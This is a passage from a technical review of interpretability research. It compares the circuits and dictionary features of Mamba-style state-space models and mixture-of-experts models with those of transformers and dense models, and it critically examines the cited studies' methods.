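As far as anyone has tested, state-space models use matching features only partly in the same way. Mamba copies text from earlier in its context in much the same steps as a transformer, but it stores the information at a different position and seems to retrieve it less precisely. The feature-matching results for Mamba and Pythia don't show whether the models use features in the same way, because two models can represent the same things but compute and store them differently. For example, both models might have a feature that fires on surnames following "Lena", and the two dictionaries would look the same even if one model computed it with attention and the other with a convolution.

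To compare the computation, researchers change something inside a model and measure how its output changes.

### How Mamba completes a repeated pair

The clearest comparison involves induction: if the tokens A B appeared earlier and A appears again, the model predicts B. Suppose a text mentions "Lena Ortiz" and later says "Lena" again. A transformer completes the name with two attention heads, which are separate attention operations within a layer:

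1. At "Ortiz", a previous-token head records in the residual stream that the token before it was "Lena".
2. At the second "Lena", an induction head in a later layer looks for a token that followed "Lena", finds "Ortiz" and raises its score as the next token.

Wang and colleagues traced the same behavior in Mamba-130M, where most of the work happens in layer 17 of 24 (counting from zero):

1. At the token after "Ortiz", the layer's short convolution blends information from "Lena" and "Ortiz".
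2. The result updates the layer's state, which carries the pair forward.
3. At the second "Lena", the layer reads "Ortiz" out of the state.

They found these steps with path patching. This method runs the model on the original text and on a copy with one token changed, then inserts one component's value from the second run into the first, letting the effect spread only along chosen paths. If the logit of B (its raw score as the next token) falls sharply, the component carried information needed to predict B. Each condition used 128 random sequences, with the two A's between 8 and 128 tokens apart.

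| Component replaced | Token changed | Average change in B's logit |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 17 state, just before the second A | B | −8.1 to −10.2 |
| Layer 20 state, just before the second A | B | −0.7 to −2.0 |
| Input to the layer 17 state, at the token after B | B | −9.1 to −16.8 |
| Input to the layer 17 state, at B itself | B | About 0 |
| Input to the layer 17 convolution, at B | B | −9.1 to −15.2 |
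| Input to the layer 17 convolution, at A | A | −8.3 to −11.4 |

The third and fourth rows show where the information enters the state, and the last two show that the convolution collects it from both A and B. Layer 17 clearly dominates, but other layers may also be part of the circuit. When the two A's were 64 or 128 tokens apart, replacing the state of layer 12 lowered the logit by about 2, more than replacing that of layer 20 did, although Wang and colleagues describe layers other than 17 and 20 as mostly irrelevant.

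Wang and colleagues conclude that Mamba and transformers implement the same induction algorithm. This seems right at the level of the steps above, since both models join a token to its predecessor, store the pair and look it up later. But Wang and colleagues report patching results only for Mamba. They compare these with the standard account of induction in transformers and acknowledge that the comparison is qualitative. They also replaced whole vectors and states rather than individual dictionary features. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the features that match across the two models are the ones each model uses for induction.

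### The one-token delay

A transformer stores the pair at B, while Mamba stores it one token later. The design doesn't seem to require this delay, since the convolution covers the current token and the three before it, so its input at B already includes both A and B. Wang and colleagues call the delay "off by one" and say they don't know why it forms or what it is for.

The delay also appears in a second task, indirect object identification. A text might introduce three friends called Isaac, Lucas and Lauren, then stop partway through a sentence about Lauren and Isaac giving someone a necklace. The model should supply the missing name, Lucas. Wang and colleagues found that information about each name enters Mamba's state at the token after the name. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso had already reported this delay in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024). They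 studied a larger model, Mamba-370M, in which the convolution in layer 39 of 48 shifts names one position forward, and they couldn't explain the shift either. The task doesn't obviously require joining a name to its neighbor, so joining pairs is probably not the full reason for the delay.

A third case comes from small models trained on artificial data. In *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) trained several architectures to recall values from a list of key-value pairs. Given "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C", for example, the model should answer 3. In nine of the ten Mamba models that learned the task to some degree, the convolution moved information about a key to the next key in the list. In the example, information about A would move to C, the token right after A's value. This appears to be the same one-token delay, although Arora and colleagues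 don't make the connection.

Their other experiments suggest that Mamba does not need the delay. Mamba still learned the task when the convolution covered only the current token and the previous one. At C, that convolution covers 2 and C but not A, so these models presumably joined A and 2 at the value itself. On another task, in which a key and its value can be several tokens apart, Mamba models trained without any convolution stored the association at the value, as transformers do. Mamba therefore seems to learn the delay when its convolution is wide enough, rather than because its state has a fixed size.

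Because of this delay, anyone applying transformer methods to Mamba may not find the information about a word where they expect it. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso allowed for this when they edited names inside the model. They averaged the input to layer 39's state at the token after each name, then subtracted the average for one name and added the average for another. The new name then scored higher than the original more than 95% of the time. Adding and subtracting directions in this way also works in transformers, so the two architectures seem to have at least this in common. The averages were interchangeable among the first three names in the text, but much less so with names appearing for the second time.

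### Retrieval in larger models

Whether two models appear to use the same mechanism can depend on where researchers intervene. Arora and colleagues first intervened only between layers. In transformers, restoring the information at the value recovered the right answer, as expected from induction. In most Mamba models, only restoring it at the final query worked, so Mamba seemed to retrieve the answer in a single step. They found the convolution's role only when they intervened inside the layer, and then concluded that Mamba also performs a form of induction.

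Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, studied much larger models trained on ordinary text. They looked at how models answer multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard test of knowledge, and found two stages. A gather head condenses each answer option into its last token. An aggregate head in a later layer then combines these summaries, giving the most weight to the correct option. They found this in the transformer Llama-3.1-8B and in Falcon-Mamba-7B. (Mamba has no attention heads, but one can rewrite the way each of its channels mixes tokens as an attention pattern.)

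The two stages occur at similar relative depths, at layers 16 and 17 of 32 in Llama and layers 35 and 36 of 64 in Falcon-Mamba. Matching features also appear at similar relative depths in Pythia and Mamba. Bick and colleagues studied Llamba-8B too, a Mamba-2 model trained to imitate Llama, but its resemblance to Llama is weaker evidence because the training encouraged that resemblance.

Mamba carries out the two stages less sharply. Its attention patterns spread to neighboring tokens, and it needs more components. With many layers and heads removed from both models, Llama reached 98% of its original MMLU score with one aggregate head, while Falcon-Mamba needed four channels to reach 86%. But a Mamba channel is much smaller than a Llama head, so these counts exaggerate the difference.

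Another of their experiments tested knowledge separately from the ability to look things up in the text. They trained each layer of a Mamba-2 model to imitate the corresponding Llama layer, then assembled the layers. The assembled model scored 64% on tests of knowledge, close to Llama's 69%, but only 33% on MMLU, where Llama scored 67%. Putting Llama's own layer 17 back raised the MMLU score to 50%, while most other replacements made little difference or lowered it. So a state-space model can have most of a transformer's knowledge and still be much worse at retrieving an answer from its prompt. A comparison of features could easily miss this weakness because it is concentrated in a few components.

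Bick and colleagues think their results conflict with those of Arora and colleagues, and attribute the conflict to the use of shallow models and synthetic tasks. The results conflict less than they seem to, because Arora and colleagues also found a two-stage process when they looked inside Mamba's layers.

### Features of the recurrent state

A dictionary trained on the residual stream covers what a layer reads out of its state, but not the rest of the state. The state can be far larger than the stream. In the model that *WriteSAE* (Young, 2026) studies most closely, each head's state is a 128 × 128 matrix, or 16,384 numbers, and each layer has 16 heads.

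That model is Qwen3.5-0.8B, which mixes attention layers with a kind of recurrent layer called Gated DeltaNet. Leaving out a term that erases old content, a head updates its state $S_t$ and reads from it as follows:

$$S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1} + \beta_t\, \mathbf{v}_t \mathbf{k}_t^\top, \qquad \mathbf{o}_t = S_t\, \mathbf{q}_t$$

The key $\mathbf{k}_t$ determines which later queries $\mathbf{q}$ retrieve the new content, and the value $\mathbf{v}_t$ is what they retrieve. The number $\alpha_t$ controls how much of the old state is lost, and $\beta_t$ controls how strongly the new token changes the state.

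A transformer has no direct counterpart to $S_t$. Its cache also contains keys and values, but keeps a separate pair for every token instead of adding them into one matrix.

Young trained dictionaries on these states and gave each feature the same form as a single write, $\mathbf{v}_i \mathbf{w}_i^\top$. A feature can therefore replace one of the model's own writes, which a residual-stream feature can't do. In the head Young examined most closely, 316 of 2,048 features were active on held-out text. One fires on delimiters next to the numerals in lists, another on pieces of newly introduced proper nouns, and a third on the continuation of factual statements. Of the 316 active features, 222 resemble the model's own writes at the tokens where they fire, though only loosely, with an average cosine similarity of 0.26. The other 94 don't, but they did about equally well in the tests below.

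The main test replaces one of the model's writes with the feature and measures how much the model's predictions change. Young counts a replacement as a success if the predictions change less than they would if the write were deleted. A feature no better than deletion would succeed about half the time.

| Model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B (Gated DeltaNet) | 92.4% |
| Mamba-2-370M | 88.1% |
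| DeltaNet-1.3B (the same kind of write, without forgetting) | 48.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B (Gated DeltaNet) | 48% |
| RWKV-7-1.5B | 45.3% |

The method works on two of the five models. Young also counts RWKV-7 as a success, but its rate is below 50%. The failure on Qwen3.5-4B is perhaps more worrying, because that model has the same kind of recurrent layer as the smaller Qwen. Young suggests that training a dictionary to reconstruct the whole state doesn't ensure that its features correspond to individual writes, especially in larger models.

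Doing better than deletion is also a fairly easy test to pass. In layer 9 of the small Qwen model, the typical disturbance was 63% smaller with the feature than with deletion, but in layers 1 and 17 it was only 27% and 29% smaller. The features' matching form doesn't always help either. On the small Qwen model, an ordinary dictionary did just as well (91.4% against 91.3%) once Young had reduced its output to a single write. In a smaller test on Mamba-2, the features with the matching form did better (83% against 76%).

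Young also derived a formula for how much a small write in Gated DeltaNet changes the logit of a later token:

$$\Delta \ell \approx G\, (\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{q}_t)\, (\mathbf{v}_i \cdot \mathbf{u})$$

where $G$ measures how much of the write survives until token $t$ and $\mathbf{u}$ is the output vector of the token whose logit changes. The formula reportedly explains 98% of the variance in the measured changes without any fitted parameters. But the paper's appendix describes fitting $G$ separately for each combination of prompt, feature and token, and with that much freedom a close fit is weak evidence. In a separate test on 2,000 single writes, the formula predicted the direction of the change correctly 84.6% of the time, but its predictions of the size had a correlation of only 0.16 with the measured changes.

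The interventions on generated text had mixed results:

- Erasing one feature's contribution where it normally fires lowered the log-probability of the most affected token by 0.116, which makes that token about 11% less likely.
- Writing a chosen direction into the small Qwen model's state at three consecutive tokens, at three times the normal strength, made a target word appear more often. For words that the model had initially ranked between 100th and 1,000th, the rate rose from 33% to 100%. Across all four groups of target words it rose from 8.3% to 25%. If the groups were equal in size, as the numbers suggest, this means that the other three stayed at zero.
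- The same edit had no effect on Mamba-2 in 3,600 trials.
- In Qwen3.5-4B, amplifying features associated with the ends of sentences cut the number of line breaks from 16.8 to 11.2 per 400 tokens. A similar attempt with features for proper nouns did nothing.

Neither Young nor Wang and colleagues matched features of a recurrent state to features of a transformer's attention or cache, and Young places ordinary attention outside the study's scope. One could test for matches by training a similar dictionary on products of a transformer's keys and values, then checking which features fire on the same text. But when only the dictionary's seed changes, fewer than 1% of Young's features reappear with a cosine similarity above 0.9. That threshold is stricter than the 0.7 used in most studies of the residual stream, and features with different directions could still fire on the same tokens. Even so,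 until a second dictionary for the same model gives similar features, a mismatch between two architectures would be weak evidence that they represent text differently.

### Do other transformer methods work on Mamba?

Several methods developed for transformers also work on Mamba, though some need adjusting. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso cite a 2024 study by Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, which found that three of them work. One steers a model by adding a direction to its activations, and another trains probes to detect knowledge in a model even when its answer is false. The third, the tuned lens, refines the logit lens and estimates from a middle layer what the model would predict if it stopped there.

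Fact editing also carries over to Mamba. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME, which changes a single fact by altering one weight matrix. In GPT models, it works best in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) applied ROME to Mamba, but they had difficulty with another standard technique, blocking the flow of information from one token to another. In a transformer, setting a single attention score to minus infinity does this. In Mamba, the convolution mixes neighboring tokens before the state is updated, so information about a word can also travel through the tokens after it.

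*Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025) later adapted the blocking technique to Mamba, comparing GPT-2 with Mamba-1 and Mamba-2. It finds that when recalling facts, Mamba-1 relies heavily on the final token and little on early ones, while Mamba-2 draws more evenly on the whole text. A result for one state-space model may therefore not hold even for its successor.

Other evidence suggests that Mamba might concentrate factual knowledge more than a transformer does. In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Sunku Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed parts of each model's activations and measured perplexity, a measure of prediction error, on prompts about nine kinds of fact. They report that Mamba's perplexity rose by 394%, but that figure is for one kind of fact, and the average rise in their results is about 200%. The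 transformer's perplexity fell for seven of the nine kinds. Removing parts that store facts shouldn't improve a model's recall, so the test may have removed the wrong parts of the transformer. This makes the result weak evidence of a difference between the architectures.

In the same study, multiplying selected activations by 2 or 5 raised scores by an average of 8.27% across seven state-space models and six benchmarks. This differs from steering a model toward a concept, and it doesn't show that Mamba's features work like a transformer's.

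Some transformer behaviors have a recognizable counterpart in Mamba that is hard to trace to specific components. Transformers often direct much of their attention to a few tokens that carry little meaning, such as the first token of a text. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026) describes a similar "state sink" in Mamba, where boundary tokens such as line breaks strongly activate the gate that controls state updates. In Mamba-1, the channels that respond most strongly to these tokens also cause the effect. In Mamba-2, the units that respond most strongly don't necessarily cause it, and more than one set of units can account for it.

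The state sink is relevant to Nagaraj and colleagues' suggestion that Mamba resets its state at structural boundaries. In Mamba's update rule, a higher value of this gate makes the state retain less of the past and take in more of the current token, which is roughly what a reset would require. But nobody has shown that the features Nagaraj and colleagues found for headings and web addresses control the gate. A test would remove those features and measure whether the gate still responds.

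## How do the features of mixture-of-experts models differ from those of dense models?

Mixture-of-experts and dense models probably differ more in their neurons than in their dictionary features, but the evidence for both is weak. Neurons inside an expert seem to respond to fewer unrelated concepts than neurons in a dense model do, though the test used to measure this favors mixture-of-experts models. The most direct comparison of dictionary features, which covers two very small models, classed 82% of features as shared, but its method fixed part of that percentage in advance.

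Three studies supply most of the evidence, and each measures something different:

| Evidence | Models | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Toy models | Tiny autoencoders on synthetic data | Overlap between feature directions inside an expert |
| Crosscoder | Two 5-layer language models | Features in a layer's output |
| Neuron probes | 12 open language models | How well a few neurons identify a concept |

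### Toy models

Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, extended the toy models that Elhage and colleagues had built to study superposition. The input $x$ is a list of $n$ numbers, one per synthetic feature. Each number is usually zero and otherwise random between 0 and 1. The dense model compresses the list into $m$ dimensions and then tries to recover it:

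$$h = Wx, \qquad \hat{x} = \text{ReLU}\left(W^\top h + b\right)$$

Column $W_i$ is the model's direction for feature $i$. In the mixture-of-experts version, each expert has its own $W$ and $b$. A router picks $k$ of the $E$ experts for each input, and the output is a weighted sum of the chosen experts' reconstructions.

To measure superposition, they compute the fraction of a dimension that each feature has to itself:

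$$D_i = \frac{\|W_i\|^2}{\sum_j \left(\hat{W}_i \cdot W_j\right)^2}$$

where $\hat{W}_i$ is $W_i$ scaled to length 1. A feature that is perpendicular to all the others has a $D_i$ of 1. If two features share a single dimension by pointing in opposite directions, each has a $D_i$ of ½.

The first comparison used 20 features and six dimensions. The dense model used all six dimensions together, while the mixture-of-experts model split them evenly among three experts and used one expert at a time. The dense model stored 10 features and the mixture-of-experts model stored 8. Any two features could interfere in the dense model, but only features in the same expert could interfere in the mixture-of-experts model, because its experts never ran together. This is the basis for the claim that both kinds of model learn a similar number of features but that the features interfere less in mixture-of-experts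 models.

In the larger test, which had 100 features and 20 dimensions, the models did not store a "similar number" of features. The dense model stored well over one feature per dimension, while the mixture-of-experts models stored close to one, so some of the drop in interference came from storing fewer features. The dense model also reconstructed its input more accurately at every level of sparsity, although the gap narrowed as the number of experts grew.

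Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson also report that superposition falls as the number of experts rises from 4 to 10 to 20. I would be careful with this trend, as it may come from the formula for features per dimension:

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{e=1}^{E} p_e\, \frac{\|W^e\|_F^2}{m}$$

The paper describes $p_e$ both as the probability that the router uses expert $e$ and as the expert's average weight in the output. The probabilities would add up to $k$, the number of experts the model runs at a time, but the weights add up to 1. If the score was calculated from the weights, dividing by $k$ would halve it for the 10-expert model, which runs two experts at a time, and cut it to a fifth for the 20-expert model, which runs five. That could produce the trend even if the experts were equally crowded. The comparison between the dense model and the 4-expert model isn't affected, because the 4-expert model runs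 one expert at a time.

Another experiment added experts while keeping the number of active parameters fixed. In the dense toy model, a small change in a feature's rarity or importance can abruptly switch it from being ignored to having its own dimension or sharing one. With more experts, these switches became gradual and superposition fell. But each added expert also added dimensions, which would be expected to reduce superposition anyway.

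Even in toy mixture-of-experts models, an expert can have no feature free of superposition. In 100 models with 10 experts each, trained on 100 features, this was true of 461 of the 1,000 experts, although the experts in each model had 100 dimensions between them, enough to give every feature its own.

Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson use "monosemantic" for features with little overlap. Such features can still be spread across several neurons, because perpendicular directions don't have to line up with neurons. The toy models therefore give a reason to expect less overlap between features inside an expert, but they don't test whether each of the expert's neurons has one meaning. They also have no residual stream in which the outputs of different layers and experts are added together.

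### A crosscoder trained on both kinds of model

Chaudhari was also the first author of the crosscoder study, which used real text. There, Chaudhari and colleagues trained a 5-layer dense model and a 5-layer mixture-of-experts model with equal numbers of active parameters. Both learned from the same 1 billion or so tokens, split evenly between scientific papers, code and simple English stories, and went through them twice. The crosscoder took the output of the third layer of each model and explained about 87% of the variance. Its features divide as follows:

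| Group | Features | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | 18,940 | 82.1% |
| Dense only | 3,226 | 14.0% |
| Mixture-of-experts only | 910 | 3.9% |

The dense model thus has about 3.5 times as many exclusive features. This is a little surprising, because a mixture-of-experts model with the same number of active parameters has more total parameters and might be expected to learn more. Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that mixture-of-experts models develop more specialized representations, while dense models spread information over more general features.

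This reading has several problems. When researchers compare a model with its fine-tuned version, the relative decoder norms usually form three clear groups, and the cut-offs fall in the gaps between them. Chaudhari and colleagues found no such groups, so their counts depend on where they set the cut-off, and their choice, a norm ratio of 60%, is loose.

A difference in activation scale could also create the imbalance. If the dense model's activations were 1.7 times as large, the rule would classify evenly shared features as dense-only. Smaller differences would push borderline features into the same class. Chaudhari and colleagues don't mention putting the activations on a common scale, and the difference can be large. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) reports that the residual activations of gpt-oss-20b, an open mixture-of-experts model from OpenAI, are about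 34 times as large as those of several dense models.

The 82% figure includes the tied features, which have one decoder vector for both models and so count as shared whatever the models learned. Chaudhari and colleagues don't give the number of tied features. If there were 8,000, then 73% of the features that were free to become exclusive ended up shared, but if there were 16,000, only 42% did.

Most of the other shared features have decoders that point in different directions, which the rotation problem would explain. But some have a cosine of about −1 between their decoders, which unrelated coordinates wouldn't produce. These features may cancel tied features in one of the two reconstructions. Suppose a tied feature adds a vector $\mathbf{d}$ to both reconstructions, and another feature adds $\mathbf{d}$ to the dense model's and $-\mathbf{d}$ to the other's. When both are equally active,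 they add $2\mathbf{d}$ to the dense reconstruction and nothing to the other. Together they behave like one dense-only feature, yet the rule counts both as shared. If this is common, the true share is below 82%.

How often the features fire doesn't support the conclusion about specialization either. The features exclusive to the mixture-of-experts model fire on more tokens than the shared ones, and the dense-only features fire on fewer. A specialized feature should normally fire on fewer tokens. The mixture-of-experts result could instead come from the crosscoder's bias against exclusive features that fire rarely. But that bias wouldn't explain why the dense-only features fire on fewer tokens. To tell whether the features are specialized, someone would have to look at what they respond to, which Chaudhari and colleagues leave to future work.

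Finally, the study didn't compare two dense models trained from different seeds. Two such models would also have produced some exclusive features, perhaps in uneven numbers. Without knowing how many, it's hard to say whether the 14% and 3.9% reflect the architecture at all. I think the study is decent evidence that a crosscoder can find a lot in common between the two kinds of model, but very weak evidence about how they differ.

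### Are an expert's neurons easier to interpret?

The third study is much larger. Herbst and colleagues tested six dense and six mixture-of-experts models on 58 concepts, including adverbs, LaTeX superscripts, import statements in code and words in capitals. For each concept they collected 5,000 tokens, half of which were examples of it. They then did the following for every dense feed-forward layer and every expert:

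1. Find the $k$ neurons whose average activation differs most between examples and non-examples.
2. Train a linear classifier to recognize the concept from those $k$ neurons alone.
3. Test it on a quarter of the tokens, which they had held back.

They used values of $k$ from 1 to 64 and scored each classifier by F1, which combines the share of its positive answers that are right with the share of true examples it finds. If one neuron is enough, that neuron tracks the concept, but if the classifier needs dozens, the concept is spread across them.

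The best experts often scored close to their maximum with a single neuron. Dense models did much worse with one neuron and improved as the number of neurons, $k$, grew. This pattern held for all four categories of concept. To check whether the total number of parameters could explain the difference, Herbst and colleagues compared OLMoE-1B-7B with OLMo-7B, a dense model from the same family that uses about seven times as many parameters on each token. OLMoE still did better.

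They also found that neurons were cleaner in models with sparser routing. Mixtral-8x7B, which uses a quarter of its experts for each token, scored lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 6%. They suggest that the trend toward sparser routing is making models more monosemantic. But these models differ in many other ways. For example, each Mixtral expert has 14,336 neurons, compared with 768 in Qwen, and Mixtral was the only model they ran at 8-bit precision. Isolating the effect of routing would require training models that differ only in the fraction of experts used.

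### Does the test favor mixture-of-experts models?

I think searching for the best component biases the comparison in favor of mixture-of-experts models. For each concept, Herbst and colleagues report the score of the best layer in a dense model or the best expert in an entire mixture-of-experts model. OLMo-7B has 32 layers to choose from, while OLMoE has 1,024 experts. The best of many noisy scores tends to be too high, and the scores for experts are noisier because each expert is tested only on the tokens that the router sends to it.

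Here is a rough estimate of the effect. It assumes that every candidate would truly score 80%, that the errors are independent, that routing is even, and that the best candidate was picked using the same held-out scores that the study reports:

| Model | Candidates | Test tokens for each | Expected gain from picking the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B (dense) | 32 layers | 1,250 | 2 points |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 256 experts | 312 | 6 points |
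| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1,024 experts | 156 | 10 points |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6,144 experts | 78 | 17 points |

These figures are probably too high, because real experts vary a lot in quality and their scores can't exceed 100%. But the order of the figures is still informative. The gain is larger for mixture-of-experts models than for the dense model, and it grows as routing becomes sparser. Herbst and colleagues attribute this pattern to cleaner neurons.

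The filter itself may be a bigger problem. The 5,000 tokens are balanced before filtering, but the tokens that reach a particular expert needn't be. If the router sends an expert mostly examples of the concept, a classifier can score well by always answering yes:

| Share of the expert's tokens that are examples | F1 of always answering yes |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.67 |
| 80% | 0.89 |
| 90% | 0.95 |
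| 95% | 0.97 |

The search for the best expert would tend to pick these cases, in which the router has already selected for the concept and the neuron has little left to distinguish. A dense layer is always tested on the balanced set, where answering yes every time scores 0.67. Herbst and colleagues acknowledge that the router acts as a coarse filter, and they filter on purpose to study what an expert represents within its own share of the data. But they don't describe rebalancing the tokens afterward.

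The controls, which matched models by active parameters and compared OLMoE with OLMo-7B, don't address either problem. A better control would give the dense model the same advantages. One could divide OLMo's neurons into 64 groups per layer, test each group only on the tokens that OLMoE's router sends to one of its experts, and report the best group. Alternatively, one could test every expert on all 5,000 tokens, counting its neurons as zero when the router doesn't pick it.

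I suspect some of the difference is real. The toy models give an independent reason to expect less crowding inside experts, and the gap with OLMo-7B seems too consistent across concepts to come entirely from selection. But the size of the effect is unknown, and so is whether it grows with sparser routing.

### How neurons can differ when the residual stream doesn't

Even if experts have cleaner neurons than dense models do, a mixture-of-experts model could still have the same features in its residual stream, because different sets of neurons can produce the same output.

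For example, say that a layer has to add direction $\mathbf{u}$ to the stream for Java code, $\mathbf{v}$ for recipes and $\mathbf{w}$ for poems. Three experts could do this with one neuron each, and every neuron would have a single meaning. A dense layer could get the same result from three neurons that each respond to two topics:

| Neuron | Fires on | Writes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Java, recipes | $(\mathbf{u}+\mathbf{v}-\mathbf{w})/2$ |
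| 2 | Java, poems | $(\mathbf{u}-\mathbf{v}+\mathbf{w})/2$ |
| 3 | Recipes, poems | $(-\mathbf{u}+\mathbf{v}+\mathbf{w})/2$ |

On Java code, neurons 1 and 2 fire, and their outputs add up to $\mathbf{u}$. The other two topics work the same way. A probe limited to one neuron would confuse Java with recipes or poems in the dense model but not in the mixture-of-experts model. A dictionary trained on the layer's output would find $\mathbf{u}$, $\mathbf{v}$ and $\mathbf{w}$ in both models. So the probing study and the crosscoder study can both be right.

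Conversely, experts that are each easy to interpret can produce a combined output that is not. In an ordinary mixture-of-experts layer, each selected expert writes a vector as wide as the residual stream, and the layer adds these vectors. In *Mixture of Wide Experts*, Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026) measured how interpretable this sum is. They trained 19-layer models of both kinds on the same 10 billion tokens and examined 100 coordinates of the feed-forward output in each layer. A language model described each coordinate from passages where it was strongly active, then rated how well the description fit new passages. Their score corrects for vague descriptions that would also fit other coordinates.

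The dense model scored 0.375 and the mixture-of-experts model 0.268. After a random rotation, the scores were 0.375 and 0.289, so in both models the coordinates were no more meaningful than arbitrary directions. The descriptions for the mixture-of-experts model fit their own coordinates better than the dense model's did (0.630 against 0.573), but they scored lower after correction because they fit other coordinates nearly as well.

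A smaller experiment shows that the structure is lost when experts write over one another's output. Mankash and colleagues generated data from 32 hidden causes and trained both an ordinary mixture-of-experts model and a variant in which each expert writes only to its own coordinates. The two models' routers sorted inputs by cause about equally well, but the causes were much easier to locate in the variant's output. The variant also did better on real text, with a score of 0.523.

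The language-model result comes from one checkpoint of each kind, and the mixture-of-experts model had an unusual design, with 768 experts per layer and eight neurons in each expert. The result also concerns raw coordinates, whereas dictionaries are meant to find directions that can't be seen in the individual coordinates. Mankash and colleagues trained dictionaries for the dense model and for their variant, but not for the ordinary mixture-of-experts model, which would have been the most useful here.

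### Which experts produce which features?

Dictionaries can also show how a mixture-of-experts model divides its features among experts. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, trained dictionaries of about 1 million features on the output of three expert layers in Qwen3-30B-A3B. That output is a weighted sum of what the experts produce, so the activation of a feature splits exactly into one part per expert:

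$$f_i = b_i + \sum_{j} g_j\, \left(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{u}_j\right)$$

Here $\mathbf{u}_j$ is the output of expert $j$, $g_j$ is its weight from the router, and $\mathbf{w}_i$ and $b_i$ belong to the dictionary's encoder.

A few experts account for most of each feature's activation. In layer 30, the top expert supplied on average 51% of the positive contributions to an active feature, although the largest router weight averaged only 23%. Zhuo and colleagues define an expert as dominating a feature if it accounts for at least 20% of the feature's activation across the whole dataset. Between 57% and 62% of features had exactly one such expert, depending on the layer.

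Some of this concentration would arise in any case. With a million features, many fire in only one narrow context, such as the comparison operator in a binary search. The router will usually pick the same experts in such a context, so only those experts can contribute to the feature. The study has no dense model for comparison and no smaller dictionary to show how much the number of features matters.

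Experts are much less specialized than features. Each expert dominates about 10,000 features on average. Some experts have a clear theme. In one expert's set, 87% of the sampled features concern Java development, compared with 2% in the other experts' sets. Other experts combine themes with no obvious connection, with automatic labels such as "coding algorithms and musculoskeletal fitness" and "Christian theology and role-playing game mechanics."

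In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) argue that such combinations are typical. For each expert, they took the 20 dictionary features that best predict when the router picks it and counted how many of about 50 clusters of meaning those features fell into. The features of a single-topic expert should all fall into one cluster, while random features would fall into about 16.6. The averages were 11.3 for gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 for OLMoE, about a third of the way from random to a single topic. The single-topic prediction is too strict, since an expert for programming in general would probably cover several clusters, but the result suggests that most experts have several unrelated functions.

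They offer two reasons why training might lead to this. First, topics that rarely appear together can share an expert with little interference, just as rare features can share a dimension. Second, most models are trained with an extra loss that spreads tokens evenly over the experts. If a batch contains few topics, the router can keep that loss low only by splitting each topic among many experts.

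This conflicts with another claim by Herbst and colleagues, that a single sentence can describe most experts. They had a language model label each expert from the text where it had the most effect, and most labels scored above 0.8 for distinguishing that expert's examples from other experts' examples. When Lasy and colleagues reran the method under their own scoring, the average score was 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 on OLMoE.

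In the first test, Herbst and colleagues used equal numbers of positive and negative examples and took the positives from the expert's strongest activations. In the second, Lasy and colleagues took positives from all the text that the router sends to the expert, and these made up only 15% of the examples. Always answering yes scores 0.67 in the first test and 0.26 in the second. So the labels describe the text that activates an expert most strongly fairly well, but they are only slightly better than always answering yes at predicting all the text routed to it. Explanations built from dictionary features did better in the second test, scoring 0.49 and 0.60.

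Herbst and colleagues also wrote prompts to match the labels of 30 OLMoE experts. In most cases, the expert was among the top eight contributors to the predicted word, which is good evidence that the labels capture something real. Their control is less convincing. On prompts written for other experts, the router didn't pick the expert 80% of the time, but OLMoE uses only 8 of its 64 experts on each token, so the router leaves out an average expert 87.5% of the time.

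An expert can therefore be hard to describe even if each of its neurons tracks a single concept, because the expert as a whole may handle thousands of unrelated concepts.

### How good are dictionaries for mixture-of-experts models?

Dictionaries for large mixture-of-experts models are still less common than those for dense models. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares five public collections, and only one of them, the Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026), includes mixture-of-experts models. It covers every layer of five dense models and two mixture-of-experts models, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Individual studies add a few more. The table gives the share of variance that some of these dictionaries fail to explain, along with a dense model that *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested:

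| Model | Features | Active per token | Unexplained variance | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B, four layers | 32,768 | 32 | 0.7% to 21.8% | Lasy and colleagues |
| gpt-oss-20b, layer 16 | 131,072 | 64 or 128 | 19% to 23% | Lasy and colleagues |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, layers 4, 30 and 46 | 1,048,576 | 100 | 12.6%, 25.1%, 7.6% | Zhuo and colleagues |
| Gemma-2-2B (dense), layer 6 | About 16,000 | 38 or 76 | 22.6% or 18.6% | *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* |

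Nothing here suggests that mixture-of-experts models are especially hard to decompose, but the figures aren't comparable enough to support a stronger conclusion. The dictionaries differ in size, sparsity and training text, and those for Qwen3-30B-A3B reconstruct only what the expert layer adds to the residual stream, not the whole stream. Within a single model, the figures vary by a factor of three or more between layers, so the choice of layer could easily hide a difference between architectures. Explained variance can also mislead if a few enormous activations make up most of the variance, because a dictionary can then score well by reconstructing mainly those activations.

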